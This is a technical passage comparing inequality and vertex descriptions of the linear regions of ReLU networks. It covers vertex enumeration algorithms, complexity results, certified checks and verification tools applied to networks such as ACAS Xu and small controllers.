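An inequality takes d + 1 numbers and a vertex takes d, so the table compares how many numbers each description needs in total. It assumes a region with 2d facets and 2^d vertices, which are the limits on the two averages and the exact values for a box. The last column is the raw list for a network with 300 neurons.

| Inputs | Pruned inequalities | Vertices | Raw inequalities, 300 neurons |
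|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 900 |
| 3 | 24 | 24 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 60 | 160 | 1,800 |
| 8 | 144 | 2,048 | 2,700 |
| 10 | 220 | 10,240 | 3,300 |

For a controller with five inputs and 300 neurons, the vertices take less than a tenth as many numbers as the raw list of half-spaces. Woods and colleagues base their claim that the V-representation is briefer on this comparison. But their algorithm returns the pruned list, which takes 60 numbers, compared with 160 for the vertices.

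These figures use the limits, and actual averages can be lower. In the network with five inputs and a single layer of 16 neurons, the average region has 9.02 facets and 20.3 vertices. Describing it takes about 54 numbers with inequalities and 101 with vertices, not counting any rays, so the inequalities are still shorter.

For bounded regions with typical weights, Barnette's theorem shows exactly when listing the vertices takes fewer numbers than listing the pruned inequalities. With two inputs, it always does. With three, it does only if the region has four or five facets, and the two lists are equally long at six. With four or more inputs, it does only if the region is a simplex, and even then the difference is small. For example, a simplex with five inputs takes 30 numbers as vertices and 36 as inequalities.

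A typical region's vertex list is shorter than its raw list if the network has more than about 2^d neurons, where d is the number of inputs. The control policy has eight inputs, so it would need more than about 256 neurons, but it has only 128. Its raw list contains 1,152 numbers and an average pruned list contains at most 144, while the vertex list for a region with 256 vertices contains 2,048.

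## Computing the vertices

A program can read a region's inequalities off the network's weights, but it has to calculate the vertices from those inequalities, a process called vertex enumeration. Allamigeon, Id-Sahra and Strub (2026) describe it as one of the main bottlenecks in neural network verification and other fields that use polytopes, in *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration*. For the regions of a typical ReLU network, the best methods take time roughly proportional to the number of vertices. Vertex enumeration is therefore quick with eight inputs but impractical with several hundred.

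### Trying every combination

At a vertex, at least d inequalities hold with equality. The simplest method is to solve each set of d inequalities as equations and keep the solution if it satisfies all the other inequalities.

The raw list for the decision region around (3, 1.5) has six inequalities, which form 15 pairs. Two pairs have no solution because their lines are parallel: neurons 3 and 4, and neuron 5 and the decision boundary. The other 13 pairs each give one point. Three of these points, (1.5, 1), (4, 1) and (2.75, 2.25), satisfy all six inequalities and are the vertices. The other ten lie outside the region. For example, the lines for neurons 1 and 2 meet at (1, 1), where B has the higher score, and those for neurons 2 and 3 meet at (5, 1), where neuron 4 is on.

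Pruning first would leave three inequalities and three pairs, and every pair would give a vertex. The reduction is much larger for the control policy with eight inputs and 128 neurons. A region with 16 facets has 12,870 combinations of eight inequalities, compared with about 1.43 trillion for the raw list.

Even with a pruned list of inequalities, brute force becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A box in 20 dimensions has 40 inequalities and about a million vertices. Finding them by brute force would require solving about 138 billion systems of equations, or more than 130,000 for each vertex.

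### Adding one inequality at a time

The double description method, which Motzkin and colleagues published in 1953, starts with a few inequalities whose vertices are easy to find. It then adds the others one by one and updates the vertices each time. In the example, the triangle defined by the inequalities of neurons 1, 2 and 4 is a convenient start.

| Inequality added | Vertices lost | Vertices gained | Vertices afterwards |
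|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons 1, 2 and 4 | | | (1, 1), (4, 1), (1, 4) |
| Neuron 5: x2 ≤ x1 + 2 | (1, 4) | (1, 3), (1.5, 3.5) | (1, 1), (4, 1), (1.5, 3.5), (1, 3) |
| A beats B: x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5 | (1, 1), (1, 3), (1.5, 3.5) | (1.5, 1), (2.75, 2.25) | (1.5, 1), (4, 1), (2.75, 2.25) |

Neuron 5's inequality removes (1, 4) because 4 is more than 1 + 2. Two edges connect (1, 4) to remaining vertices, and the new vertices are where these edges cross neuron 5's boundary. The result is the linear region. The decision inequality then removes every vertex except (4, 1), whose two edges give two new vertices. Neuron 3's redundant inequality would remove no vertices.

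The margins at the two ends of an edge determine where the new vertex lies on it. At (4, 1), x1 − x2 exceeds 0.5 by 2.5, and at (1, 1) it falls short by 0.5. The boundary therefore crosses the edge five sixths of the way from (4, 1) to (1, 1), at (1.5, 1).

The method also requires identifying which pairs of vertices form an edge. The segment from (4, 1) to (1, 3) crosses the decision boundary at (2.5, 2), but this point isn't a vertex because the segment runs through the region's interior. In a simple polytope, two vertices form an edge if they share d − 1 facets, which is one facet when there are two inputs. The vertices (4, 1) and (1, 3) share none, because (4, 1) lies on the boundaries of neurons 2 and 4 and (1, 3) on those of neurons 1 and 5.

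If a user adds a condition later, the program can update the existing vertices instead of starting again. *G-ORACLE* (2026) uses the method for this reason in a search for near-optimal designs of energy systems, where new half-spaces are added repeatedly.

Allamigeon and colleagues mainly object that the intermediate polytopes can have far more vertices than the final one. Suppose 20 inputs each range from 0 to 1 and add up to at most 0.5, which gives a region with 21 vertices. If the limit on the sum comes last, the method first builds a cube with more than a million vertices and then discards all but one of them. Pruning would help here because the upper limits of 1 are redundant, but it doesn't prevent the problem in general.

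### Searching backwards from the best vertex

Reverse search, which David Avis and Komei Fukuda published in 1992, uses the simplex method for linear programs. The simplex method starts at a vertex and moves along edges to better vertices until it reaches the best one. With a fixed rule for choosing the next edge, every vertex except the best has exactly one next vertex, so the routes form a tree that leads to the best vertex. Reverse search follows this tree in the opposite direction, without building a larger polytope.

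For the linear region in the example, suppose the aim is to maximise 2x1 + x2, and the rule is to move to the neighbour with the highest value. The values are 9 at (4, 1), 6.5 at (1.5, 3.5), 5 at (1, 3) and 3 at (1, 1). Reverse search then proceeds as follows:

1. It starts at the best vertex, (4, 1), whose neighbours are (1, 1) and (1.5, 3.5).
2. The simplex method would move from (1, 1) to (4, 1), so the search visits (1, 1).
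3. The other neighbour of (1, 1) is (1, 3). From there the simplex method would move to (1.5, 3.5), not (1, 1), so the search skips it for now and returns to (4, 1).
4. The simplex method would move from (1.5, 3.5) to (4, 1), so the search visits (1.5, 3.5).
5. From there it reaches (1, 3), the last vertex, because this time the rule matches.

The search finds each vertex exactly once without keeping a record of the vertices it has visited, so it can write each vertex to a file and then delete it from memory. Allamigeon and colleagues add that several processors can share the work. The search needs a starting vertex, which a linear program can find.

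For a simple polytope with v vertices and m inequalities, reverse search takes about v × m × d steps. Each vertex has at most d neighbours, and finding each one means checking which of the m inequalities is reached first along an edge. For a region of the control policy with 16 facets and 256 vertices, this is 256 × 16 × 8, or about 33,000 steps. Even the largest conceivable region of that network, with 128 facets and 9.7 million vertices, would take about 10 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can manage.

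Both methods have mature free software. The cddlib library uses double description, and a library called lrslib uses reverse search.

### The length of the list

Any method for computing the vertices takes at least as long as writing them down. The table shows how the size of the vertex list grows with d for a region with 2d facets and 2^d vertices, which are the limits on the average numbers of facets and vertices. It assumes eight bytes per number.

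| Inputs | Vertices | Steps for reverse search | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | about 33,000 | 16 kilobytes |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 840 million | 168 megabytes |
| 30 | about 1 billion | about 1.9 trillion | 258 gigabytes |
| 784 | about 10^236 | about 10^242 | about 10^240 bytes |

At a billion steps per second, 20 inputs would take less than a second and 30 inputs about half an hour. Existing software is slower than this, but 20 inputs are still practical. The last row is for an MNIST image, where the 10^236 vertices far outnumber the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

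Even an image classifier with few neurons can have too many vertices to compute. Each of its 784 pixels has a fixed range, so the box of all possible images has 2^784 corners before the network divides it into regions.

### The work per vertex

Computing the vertices could also be hard if each one took a long time to find. This isn't a problem for simple polytopes, which include every region of a ReLU network with typical weights. The regions stay simple when the decision inequalities are added, given typical output weights. K − 1 neurons in a further layer could compute the winning class's leads over its K − 1 rivals, so the boundaries where these leads are zero also avoid the existing vertices.

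Brute force can find the same vertex more than once. For example, a network with three inputs could have eight neurons with preactivations ±x1 ± x2 ± x3 − 1, one for each combination of signs. The region where all eight neurons are off is an octahedron with six vertices. Four facets meet at each vertex, and any three of their inequalities determine it, so brute force finds every vertex four times.

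Shifting the octahedron's facets slightly would make it simple, but would split each of its six vertices into two joined by a very short edge, for a total of 12. The rule lrslib uses for such polytopes has the same effect as this shift, so lrslib works through 12 cases to find the six vertices.

The waste grows quickly with the number of inputs. Houska, Müller and Villanueva (2024), in *Polyhedral Control Design*, note that the octahedron's counterpart in d dimensions has 2d vertices and 2^d facets. With eight inputs, it has 16 vertices and 256 facets. By Barnette's theorem, a simple polytope with 256 facets in eight dimensions has at least 1,738 vertices, so the search would go through at least 1,738 cases to find the 16.

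Symmetric weights like these are one way for more than d boundaries to meet at a point. Others are:

- **No biases.** Every first-layer boundary passes through the origin, so many facets can meet there.
- **Rounded weights.** If a network stores each weight and bias in only a few bits, coincidences become much more likely.
- **Pruned biases.** Setting weights to zero is usually harmless as long as the biases keep arbitrary values, because a small change in one bias moves that neuron's boundary away from a point where d others meet. Pruning that also sets biases to zero removes this protection.

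There is no quick general test for such cases. Kaibel and Pfetsch report that deciding from the inequalities whether a polytope is simple is NP-complete. However, a program that lists the vertices can detect any vertex where more than d inequalities hold with equality.

### What complexity theory rules out

For a fixed number of inputs d, a method by Bernard Chazelle finds all the vertices in time proportional to m^⌊d/2⌋, where m is the number of inequalities. The maximum number of vertices grows at the same rate, so no method can do better in the worst case. The hardness results below therefore concern a growing number of inputs, and they are no obstacle for a controller with only a few.

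Counting the vertices is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Even deciding whether a polytope has at least k vertices is NP-hard, and Kaibel and Pfetsch note that this remains true for simple polytopes. For a network with many inputs, a user therefore has no quick way to find the exact number of vertices before computing them, although the number of facets gives upper and lower bounds.

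Estimating the number of vertices can be just as hard as counting them exactly. Guo and Jerrum (2026), in *Approximate counting of vertices of 0/1 polytopes*, proved that approximate counting is NP-hard even when every coordinate of every vertex is 0 or 1. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found the main ideas of the proof. The proof turns a graph into a polytope, with two variables between 0 and 1 for each node. For each link between two nodes, their four variables must add up to at least 2. The vertices then correspond one to one to certain labellings of the graph, whose number was already known to be hard to approximate.

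For a graph with a single link, the polytope is a four-dimensional cube cut by one inequality, with 11 vertices. A ReLU network with one neuron per link and inputs between 0 and 1 can produce any of these polytopes. But the weights have to be special, since the new boundaries pass exactly through corners of the cube. The theorem therefore doesn't show that estimates are hard for typical weights.

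The vertices of these polytopes are easy to list, so counting them is hard only because the list can be long. Bussieck and Lübbecke (1998), in *The vertex set of a 0/1-polytope is strongly P-enumerable*, showed that the time per vertex stays manageable. One can set the coordinates to 0 or 1 one at a time and use a linear program to drop every choice that leaves no points. Every remaining choice leads to at least one vertex, so the search wastes little time on dead ends.

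Researchers judge a method for general polytopes by whether it runs in time polynomial in the combined size of the inequalities and the vertex list. Leonid Khachiyan and four co-authors proved in 2008 that no such method exists for the vertices of unbounded polytopes unless P = NP. Their result covers finding the vertices alone. A full V-representation also includes the rays, and Allamigeon and colleagues point out that computing it reduces to the bounded case. The theorem also doesn't rule out such a method for typical ReLU regions, because they are simple polytopes and reverse search works for those whether or not they are bounded.

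The long-standing question of whether such a method exists for all bounded polytopes appears to be still open. Kaibel and Pfetsch explain that a fast method for listing the vertices would give a fast method for checking that a list is complete, and vice versa. Allamigeon and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody knows whether a complete list always has even a short proof that it is complete. A fast method for listing vertices would have answered that question too. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selected index of the company's results as of October 7, has no entry on the problem.

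### The results of November 2026

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released solutions to two famous problems close to this one. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes both, and a third result about games.

The Hirsch conjecture stated that any vertex of a polytope with m facets in d dimensions can be reached from any other in at most m − d steps along edges. The linear region in the example has four facets and two dimensions, and two steps are enough. Francisco Santos found a counterexample to the conjecture in 2010, but it exceeded the limit by only 5%. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in m and d bounds the number of steps needed for every polytope, and OpenAI proved that no such polynomial exists.

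According to Kalai, the counterexamples are simple polytopes with 2d facets, a description that also fits an average region in a large ReLU network well. This coincidence has no practical consequences. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts gives the dimension of the smallest counterexample as 10 to the power of 10^19, a figure that came from an AI system. Long routes wouldn't slow reverse search much, since it visits every vertex anyway. They matter more for the textbook simplex method, which can't always be fast if the shortest route is sometimes extremely long. Huiberts notes that real solvers don't use the textbook form, and that versions which slightly shift the inequalities provably run in polynomial time.

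OpenAI's other solution is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, so the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of inequalities and variables. With earlier polynomial-time methods, the number of operations could also increase with the number of digits in the data. Only weeks before, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) had called this an "outstanding open question".

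The algorithm makes it possible to prune redundant inequalities in strongly polynomial time, because pruning consists of one linear program per inequality. Kaibel and Pfetsch wrote that linear programming can do this in polynomial time, but that nobody knew whether strongly polynomial time was possible. For ReLU networks, the new guarantee removes a dependence on depth. An inequality from the tenth layer contains products of ten weights, so its exact coefficients have many more digits than the weights themselves, and the old guarantees became weaker as the digits increased.

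Neither result settles the problem of vertex enumeration. Polynomial-time linear programming had existed for decades without leading to a fast way to enumerate the vertices of bounded polytopes, and the Hirsch question is about the distance between two vertices, not about finding all of them.

### Checking that no vertex is missing

Rounding errors can make a program miss a vertex. The list then describes a polytope that is too small, so the ranges taken from it may be too narrow and the extreme scores not extreme enough. Exact arithmetic with fractions avoids these errors but is slower.

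*Novel upper bounds for Borsuk numbers from contact points and spherical partitions* (2026) uses a fast program and an exact check to find the vertices of about 155,000 polytopes in four and five dimensions. The program, Qhull, computes a list of vertices using rounded arithmetic, and the exact check then proves that the list is complete. The check requires exactly d inequalities to hold with equality at each vertex, where d is the dimension. For every vertex, it drops each of these inequalities in turn and looks for another vertex on the list where the remaining d − 1 also hold with equality.

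In the decision region, (1.5, 1) lies on neuron 2's boundary and the decision boundary. Dropping the decision inequality leaves neuron 2's boundary, and a search of the list finds (4, 1) there too. Dropping neuron 2's inequality instead leaves the decision boundary, where the search finds (2.75, 2.25). If (2.75, 2.25) were missing from the list, this second search would fail. If no search fails, the list is complete, because every vertex on a path along edges from a listed vertex to any other vertex of the polytope is also listed. This check suits typical ReLU regions because they are simple polytopes.

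Allamigeon and colleagues' method also handles polytopes that aren't simple. It assigns each vertex the set of directions in which that vertex is the farthest point of the polytope. A list of vertices is complete exactly when these sets together cover every direction. In the triangle, (4, 1) covers 135 degrees, (2.75, 2.25) covers 90 and (1.5, 1) covers 135, for a total of 360 degrees. A list without (2.75, 2.25) would leave a gap around the direction of increasing x2.

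Checking the coverage directly would take a lot of calculation in higher dimensions. Allamigeon and colleagues divide the directions into tiles and prove that two conditions guarantee coverage. The tiles must fit together in a way that a program can check without geometry, and one suitably chosen direction must lie in an odd number of tiles. The only other numerical work is confirming that each proposed vertex belongs to the polytope. The checker runs in Rocq, a system for computer-checked proofs, but parts of the underlying theory have only conventional proofs so far.

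They tested it on cubes and other standard families, as well as on two counterexamples to the original Hirsch conjecture in 20 and 23 dimensions. Verifying these two took 30 and 70 seconds on a laptop, compared with more than an hour for their previous method. A compiled version of the checker typically verified the vertices 1.5 to more than 5 times as fast as lrslib found them. But the checker needs a certificate built from lrslib's output, so lrslib must run first. For a list that takes lrslib a minute, certifying it would typically add up to 40 seconds, plus the time to build the certificate.

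### Extreme values without the vertices

Many questions about a region can be answered with one extreme value, which a linear program can find from the inequalities. For example, maximising x1 − x2 − 0.5 over the decision region gives A's largest lead, 2.5, and the input where it occurs, (4, 1), without listing the other two vertices.

The solver also returns a short proof of the result, consisting of a multiplier for each inequality. Here the multipliers are 1 for neuron 4, 2 for neuron 2 and zero for the rest. Adding x1 + x2 ≤ 5 once and −x2 ≤ −1 twice gives x1 − x2 ≤ 3, so the lead can't exceed 2.5. At most d inequalities need a nonzero multiplier. With eight inputs, the explanation therefore needs at most eight inequalities, often far fewer than the full list. Houska and colleagues note that the multipliers are unique for every objective exactly when the polytope, given by its pruned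 list, is simple. Each extreme value in a typical bounded region therefore has only one such explanation.

Linear programs can also find some informative inputs that aren't vertices. With three or more classes, one such input is where the winning class's score exceeds the runner-up's by the most. The program adds a variable t, requires the winning score to exceed every other score by at least t, and maximises t. A similar program finds the point in a bounded region that is farthest from the boundary. In the triangle, this point is about (2.75, 1.52), which is 0.52 from every side and may be a more representative example than any vertex.

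Finding the input farthest from (3, 1.5) in the same region is harder, because distance isn't a linear function and an ordinary linear program can't maximise it. But distance is convex, and *G-ORACLE* proves that a convex function has its maximum over a bounded polytope at a vertex. Once the vertices are known, we only need to compare three distances. The farthest vertex is (1.5, 1), at a distance of about 1.58.

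Questions that linear programs can answer remain practical with hundreds of inputs. In *PDLP*, Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025) tested a solver on 11 very large problems with between 125 million and 6.3 billion non-zero coefficients. It solved eight to within 1% of the optimum in six days or less. The modified LeNet-5 classifier that Fan and colleagues studied has 784 inputs and a raw list of 26,796 inequalities, which gives at most about 21 million coefficients. Finding one extreme score for one of its regions is therefore a smaller problem than any of the 11, while a complete list of the region's vertices could be too long to store on any computer.

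## Where vertex descriptions are used

A list of vertices stays short when a polytope has few dimensions. Tools that rely on vertices therefore analyse networks with few inputs, or take a flat slice through a larger input space. Researchers built most of them to prove that a network obeys a rule (verification) or to draw pictures of its decisions. These tasks can involve thousands of regions, whereas explaining one decision requires only one region. The tools described here date from 2019 to 2023, so their run times reflect the computers of those years.

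### Slices through a larger input space

Sotoudeh and Thakur restrict a network to a two-dimensional slice of its input space, for example by fixing all but two inputs. The slice starts as one polygon, and each neuron whose boundary crosses a polygon cuts that polygon in two. The cutting continues until the network is affine on every piece.

The five-neuron network has only two inputs, so no slicing is needed and its input plane can show how the cutting works. After the first layer, one piece is the triangle where neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off, with corners (1, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 5). Neuron 4 cuts it as follows:

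1. Compute neuron 4's preactivation at each corner. The values are −3, 1 and 1.
2. Go round the triangle and find the sides whose ends have opposite signs. These are the two sides that meet at (1, 1).
3. Put a new corner on each of these sides where the preactivation is zero. From (1, 1) to (5, 1) it rises from −3 to 1, so it reaches zero three quarters of the way along, at (4, 1). The other new corner is (1, 4).
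4. Split the triangle there. Neuron 4 is off in the piece with corners (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4), and on in the rest.

Neuron 5 then cuts the first piece in the same way. The double description method discards one side of each cut, while this method keeps both.

The method cuts polytopes and applies linear maps to them. Cutting is generally easier with inequalities, and mapping is generally easier with vertices. Polygons avoid this trade-off because each side joins two consecutive corners, so a program doesn't have to search for the edges. A bounded polygon also has as many corners as sides, so neither description can become much longer than the other.

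The pieces of a rectangular slice also have few corners. If the weights are typical, the average is exactly four per piece, however many neurons or inputs the network has. This follows from counting the corners of each piece separately and adding them up. Each crossing of two boundaries inside the rectangle is a corner of four pieces, each point where a boundary meets the rectangle's edge is a corner of two, and each corner of the rectangle is a corner of one. By Euler's formula, the number of pieces is 1, plus the number of inside crossings, plus half the number of edge points, which is a quarter of the total number of corners. For example, if both inputs of the five-neuron network range from 0 to 10, there are eight inside crossings and ten edge points, which give 14 pieces with 32 + 20 + 4 = 56 corners.

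Sotoudeh and Thakur give two further reasons for using vertices. A two-dimensional slice remains two-dimensional when a layer maps it into a space with thousands of dimensions, and a few vertices usually describe it more briefly than inequalities do. Rounding errors are also easier to control, because an error in a vertex moves it only slightly, while an error in a boundary's slope shifts the boundary more with distance along it.

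### Maps of an aircraft's advice

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and five inputs, which describe the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft. The output is one of five advisories, such as "strong right" or "clear of conflict".

They computed eight slices of one network. Each slice fixed the intruder's heading and both speeds, and let the intruder's position vary. Each contained 30,769 to 38,965 pieces and took 10 to 13 seconds to compute on a server limited to 16 processor cores. For comparison, they divided each slice into 10,000 parts and applied DeepPoly, a method that computes approximate bounds on a network's outputs. This took about 128 to 153 seconds per slice, and the maps were still imprecise.

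The exact maps revealed some suspicious advice. When the intruder was in a certain band behind and to the left of the aircraft, the network recommended a weak left turn, towards the intruder.

A slice is exact for the inputs on it but gives no information about any others. Sotoudeh and Thakur, for example, changed a few weights to correct the network's advice on one slice, then examined a second slice on which both aircraft flew 50 kilometres per hour faster. One of their repairs was meant to make the boundary between "strong left" and "strong right" symmetrical. It raised the share of requirements that the network met from 88.5% to 97.0% on the first slice and from 88.9% to 95.6% on the second. But it also created a small area of "strong right" within an area of "weak left" on the second slice, which a map of the first slice couldn't show.

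The repair method depends on vertices because an affine function reaches its extremes on a piece at the vertices. The method can therefore check a finite list of points, often well over 30,000, instead of infinitely many inputs.

### Controllers with two inputs

A controller with two inputs needs no slicing, because polygons can cover its whole input space. Sotoudeh and Thakur checked three such controllers, including one that keeps a pendulum upright. That controller's inputs are the pendulum's angle and speed. Both start between −0.35 and 0.35, and the safety rule requires them to stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

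At each time step, the program passes the polygons of possible states through the network and a linear model of the pendulum to get the polygons for the next step. The table compares how many steps the program and ReluPlex, a solver designed for ReLU networks, could check in an hour.

| Controller | Steps checked with polygons | Steps checked with ReluPlex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51 (rule broken) | 2 |
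| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

The polygon method found the pendulum's violation after about half an hour. Its main advantage was that it could reuse the polygons from one step in the next, while ReluPlex had to start again for each number of steps. Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced the controllers' original smooth activation function with a piecewise linear one, so the results apply to the modified networks.

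### Cutting edges instead of regions

Mapping a whole network region by region repeats a lot of work. When a new neuron's boundary crosses an edge, it creates a vertex that belongs to every region around that edge. Berzins points out that there are 2^(d−1) such regions, where d is the number of inputs, so a program that cuts each region separately computes the same vertex 2^(d−1) times. In the five-neuron network, such a program would find (1.5, 3.5) twice, once on each side of neuron 4's boundary. With eight inputs, it would find each new vertex 128 times.

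Berzins's method, edge subdivision, keeps a single list of vertices and edges for the whole network and processes the neurons one at a time. If a neuron's preactivation has opposite signs at the two ends of an edge, a new vertex splits that edge in two, as in the polygon method.

The method must then add the edges that run along the new boundary. The boundary cuts exactly two edges of each two-dimensional face it crosses, and a new edge joins the new vertices on those two edges. To find these pairs of cut edges, the program labels every edge with a list of signs (plus, minus or zero), as Gaines and Bi do in their proof. Replacing one of the zeros with a plus or a minus gives the label of a face next to the edge. Two cut edges that give the same face label lie on the same face, so the program doesn't have to compare every edge with every other.

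This design suits graphics processors because the same operation applies to all the vertices at once. Berzins tested networks with four layers of 10, 20 or 40 neurons and between one and ten inputs. On a consumer graphics card, the program processed millions of vertices and edges in seconds. With two inputs, it was on average 20 times as fast as SplineCam, a tool by Humayun and colleagues that cuts regions and works only in two dimensions, partly because SplineCam ran on a CPU.

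The run time grows slightly faster than the number of vertices, and memory was the main limit on the size of the tests. Berzins called more than eight inputs impractical even for small networks, and eight can already be too many for a wider network. For the house-price network that Gaines and Bi studied, the vertex coordinates alone would take about 92 terabytes at eight bytes per number.

A user who needs only the decision boundary can discard much of the list during the computation. No later boundary can cross an edge if each later neuron, including the output, has the same sign at both ends, so the edge can be dropped. In a network with two inputs and two layers of 50 neurons, which Berzins trained to represent the outline of a rabbit, dropping such edges reduced the final number from 2,576 to 228.

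### Carrying vertices through the layers

Verification often involves finding the reachable set, which is the set of outputs the network can produce when each input stays within a given range. With five inputs, the ranges form a box with 32 corners, which a program can carry through the network one layer at a time.

Vertices make it easy to tell which neurons cut a polytope. If a neuron's preactivation has the same sign at every vertex, the neuron doesn't cut the polytope. With inequalities, the same check takes up to two linear programs, one for the preactivation's smallest value on the polytope and one for its largest. When a neuron does cut the polytope, the algorithm also needs to track which pairs of vertices form edges, and methods differ mainly in how they do this.

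*Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) stores a polytope's face lattice, a complete record of its faces and which faces contain which others. Yang, Johnson and colleagues (2021) use a smaller record in *Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence*. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) describes this record as a table of ones and zeros that shows which vertices lie on which facets. A program can find the edges of a simple d-dimensional polytope by checking which pairs of vertices share d − 1 facets.

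In *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023) store only the vertices and recompute the edges at each layer. Two vertices are not joined by an edge if their midpoint is a weighted average of the polytope's vertices with one of the two left out. In the linear region around (3, 1.5), the midpoint of (4, 1) and (1, 3) is (2.5, 2), which lies inside the triangle formed by (4, 1) and the other two vertices, so the segment from (4, 1) to (1, 3) is not an edge. A box with 32 corners has 496 pairs to test.

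The method then finds where the edges cross the neurons' boundaries, groups the points by activation pattern, applies ReLU and removes any points that are no longer vertices. Zago and colleagues also propose two approximate versions, which merge some or all of the pieces after each layer into larger convex shapes. This leaves fewer pieces to handle, but the larger shapes include outputs that the network can't produce. The approximate versions can still prove that a network satisfies a rule, but a violation they find may not be real.

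Zago and colleagues report that their exact version outperformed earlier methods on ACAS Xu. However, the algorithm as printed can miss vertices when a layer has three or more neurons. It finds where neuron boundaries cross the edges that the polytope had before the layer, and adds the point where every preactivation is zero if the polytope contains it. It can therefore miss other points where boundaries cross each other inside the polytope.

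In the five-neuron network, if both inputs range from 0 to 10, the first layer's three boundaries meet the sides of the input square at six points. Neither these points nor the square's corners lie in the triangle where neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off, so the printed algorithm would lose the whole triangle, including the input (3, 1.5). Cutting with one neuron at a time and updating the edges after each cut avoids the problem, and Zago and colleagues' proof for a single cut supports this version. Their code may already work this way.

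### Keeping the inequalities instead

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) computes reachable sets without using vertices. RPM starts with the region around one input, builds its inequalities and removes the redundant ones with linear programs. For each remaining inequality, it finds the activation pattern of the neighbouring region by switching the neuron that defines the inequality, along with any later neurons that share the same boundary. It repeats this until it has visited every region in the chosen range. It can save each finished region to disk and keep only its activation pattern in memory.

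Vincent and Schwager also tested ways to speed up pruning. An initial check of the inequalities against the region's bounding box identified as many as 90% of the redundant ones. Clarkson's method relies on shooting rays from inside the region, but this didn't help in their tests.

One comparison ran RPM and the face-lattice method on four ACAS Xu networks, using one processor core of a 2013 laptop. Both methods checked the rule that a network must never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. To check a region, RPM adds inequalities for the forbidden decision to those that define the region, then tests whether any input satisfies them all.

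| Network | Obeys the rule? | RPM (inequalities) | Face lattices (vertices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,7 | No | 0.01 seconds | 6.66 seconds |
| 1,8 | No | 0.01 seconds | 5.45 seconds |
| 3,8 | Yes | 19.72 seconds | 9.35 seconds |
| 5,6 | Yes | 31.92 seconds | 17.28 seconds |

RPM was hundreds of times as fast as the face-lattice method on the two networks that broke the rule, because it could stop at the first region with a violation. The face-lattice method has to process the whole input range through all the layers before it reaches a result. To prove that a network obeys the rule, both methods must cover the whole input range, and the face-lattice method took about half as long on that task. With five inputs, computing vertices is therefore a practical alternative to solving linear programs, and can be faster when the task involves every region.

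With two inputs, the advantage of vertices seems to be larger. RPM took 16 minutes to analyse an oscillator model with 33,946 regions, while Sotoudeh and Thakur's polygon method took 11 seconds to divide a slice of an aircraft network's input space into 33,200 pieces. The networks were similar in size, with 400 and 300 neurons respectively. But RPM ran on the old laptop and also computed which starting points lead to a stable state, so the representation accounts for only part of the difference.

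The number of regions can be a problem even in two dimensions. Vincent and Schwager's largest example models an aircraft that steers along a runway using camera images. Its two inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the error in its heading. RPM found 93,298 regions in 44 hours, or about 1.7 seconds per region. In 2026, Gaines and Bi listed millions of regions in their house-price network, but these were still only a tiny fraction of the total.

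### What an explanation can borrow

These tools are limited largely by the number of regions, so their limits are stricter than those for explaining a single decision, which involves only one region. Listing the vertices of one typical region is still practical with 20 inputs.

Slices are the most useful idea to borrow, because they turn a region with many inputs into something a person can look at. Substituting the actual values of the fixed inputs into a region's inequalities gives its slice, without carrying polygons through the network. For the control policy with eight inputs, this leaves a polygon in the two inputs that vary, and 28 small pictures would cover every pair of inputs. A slice can't have more sides than the region has facets, and it often has fewer.

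In the five-neuron network, fixing one input leaves an interval for the other. With x2 fixed at 1.5, the six inequalities for decision A reduce to 2 ≤ x1 ≤ 3.5. The explanation "with x2 at 1.5, the network chooses A whenever x1 is between 2 and 3.5" is correct for every input it covers, unlike the one based on the bounding box. But it must mention the fixed value, because the interval changes with x2. If x2 rises to 1.8, the interval shrinks to 2.3 ≤ x1 ≤ 3.2, and at (2.1, 1.8) the network chooses B by 3.9 to 3.7. For the control policy, even all 28 pictures would not show what happens when three or more inputs change together.

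The verification tools can also be used to label the pictures. Each time a program cuts a polygon, it can record the number of the neuron responsible with the new side. It can make the decision boundary the last cut and draw it in a different colour. A reader could then see which sides mark where the decision changes and which mark only a change of formula.

Sotoudeh and Thakur argue that their maps give "precise and immediate insight" into a network's behaviour, but in their experiments they measured speed and precision, not how well people understood the maps.

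## What one region leaves out: other regions and other decisions

An explanation based on one region is exact, but it may cover only a small share of the inputs that lead to the same decision. If both inputs of the five-neuron network range from 0 to 10, the triangle around (3, 1.5) makes up only 2% of the area where the network chooses A. The rest is spread over six other regions (10001, 10011, 10111, 11011, 11110 and 11111), which the triangle's inequalities and vertices don't describe. A user may also ask why the network didn't choose a different class, and the answer can lie in another region.

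### How many regions a network has

With typical weights, a single layer of n neurons divides a d-dimensional input space into

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions. Adding the boundaries one at a time shows why. With two inputs, the first line creates two regions. The second line crosses the first, which divides it into two pieces, and each piece cuts a region in two. The third line has three pieces and adds three regions. The total is 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7, which equals C(3, 0) + C(3, 1) + C(3, 2) = 1 + 3 + 3. With more inputs, the earlier boundaries divide each new boundary as they would divide a space with one dimension less, so the same argument works.

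In a wide layer, the sum grows roughly as n^d, so with eight inputs, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the number of regions by about 256.

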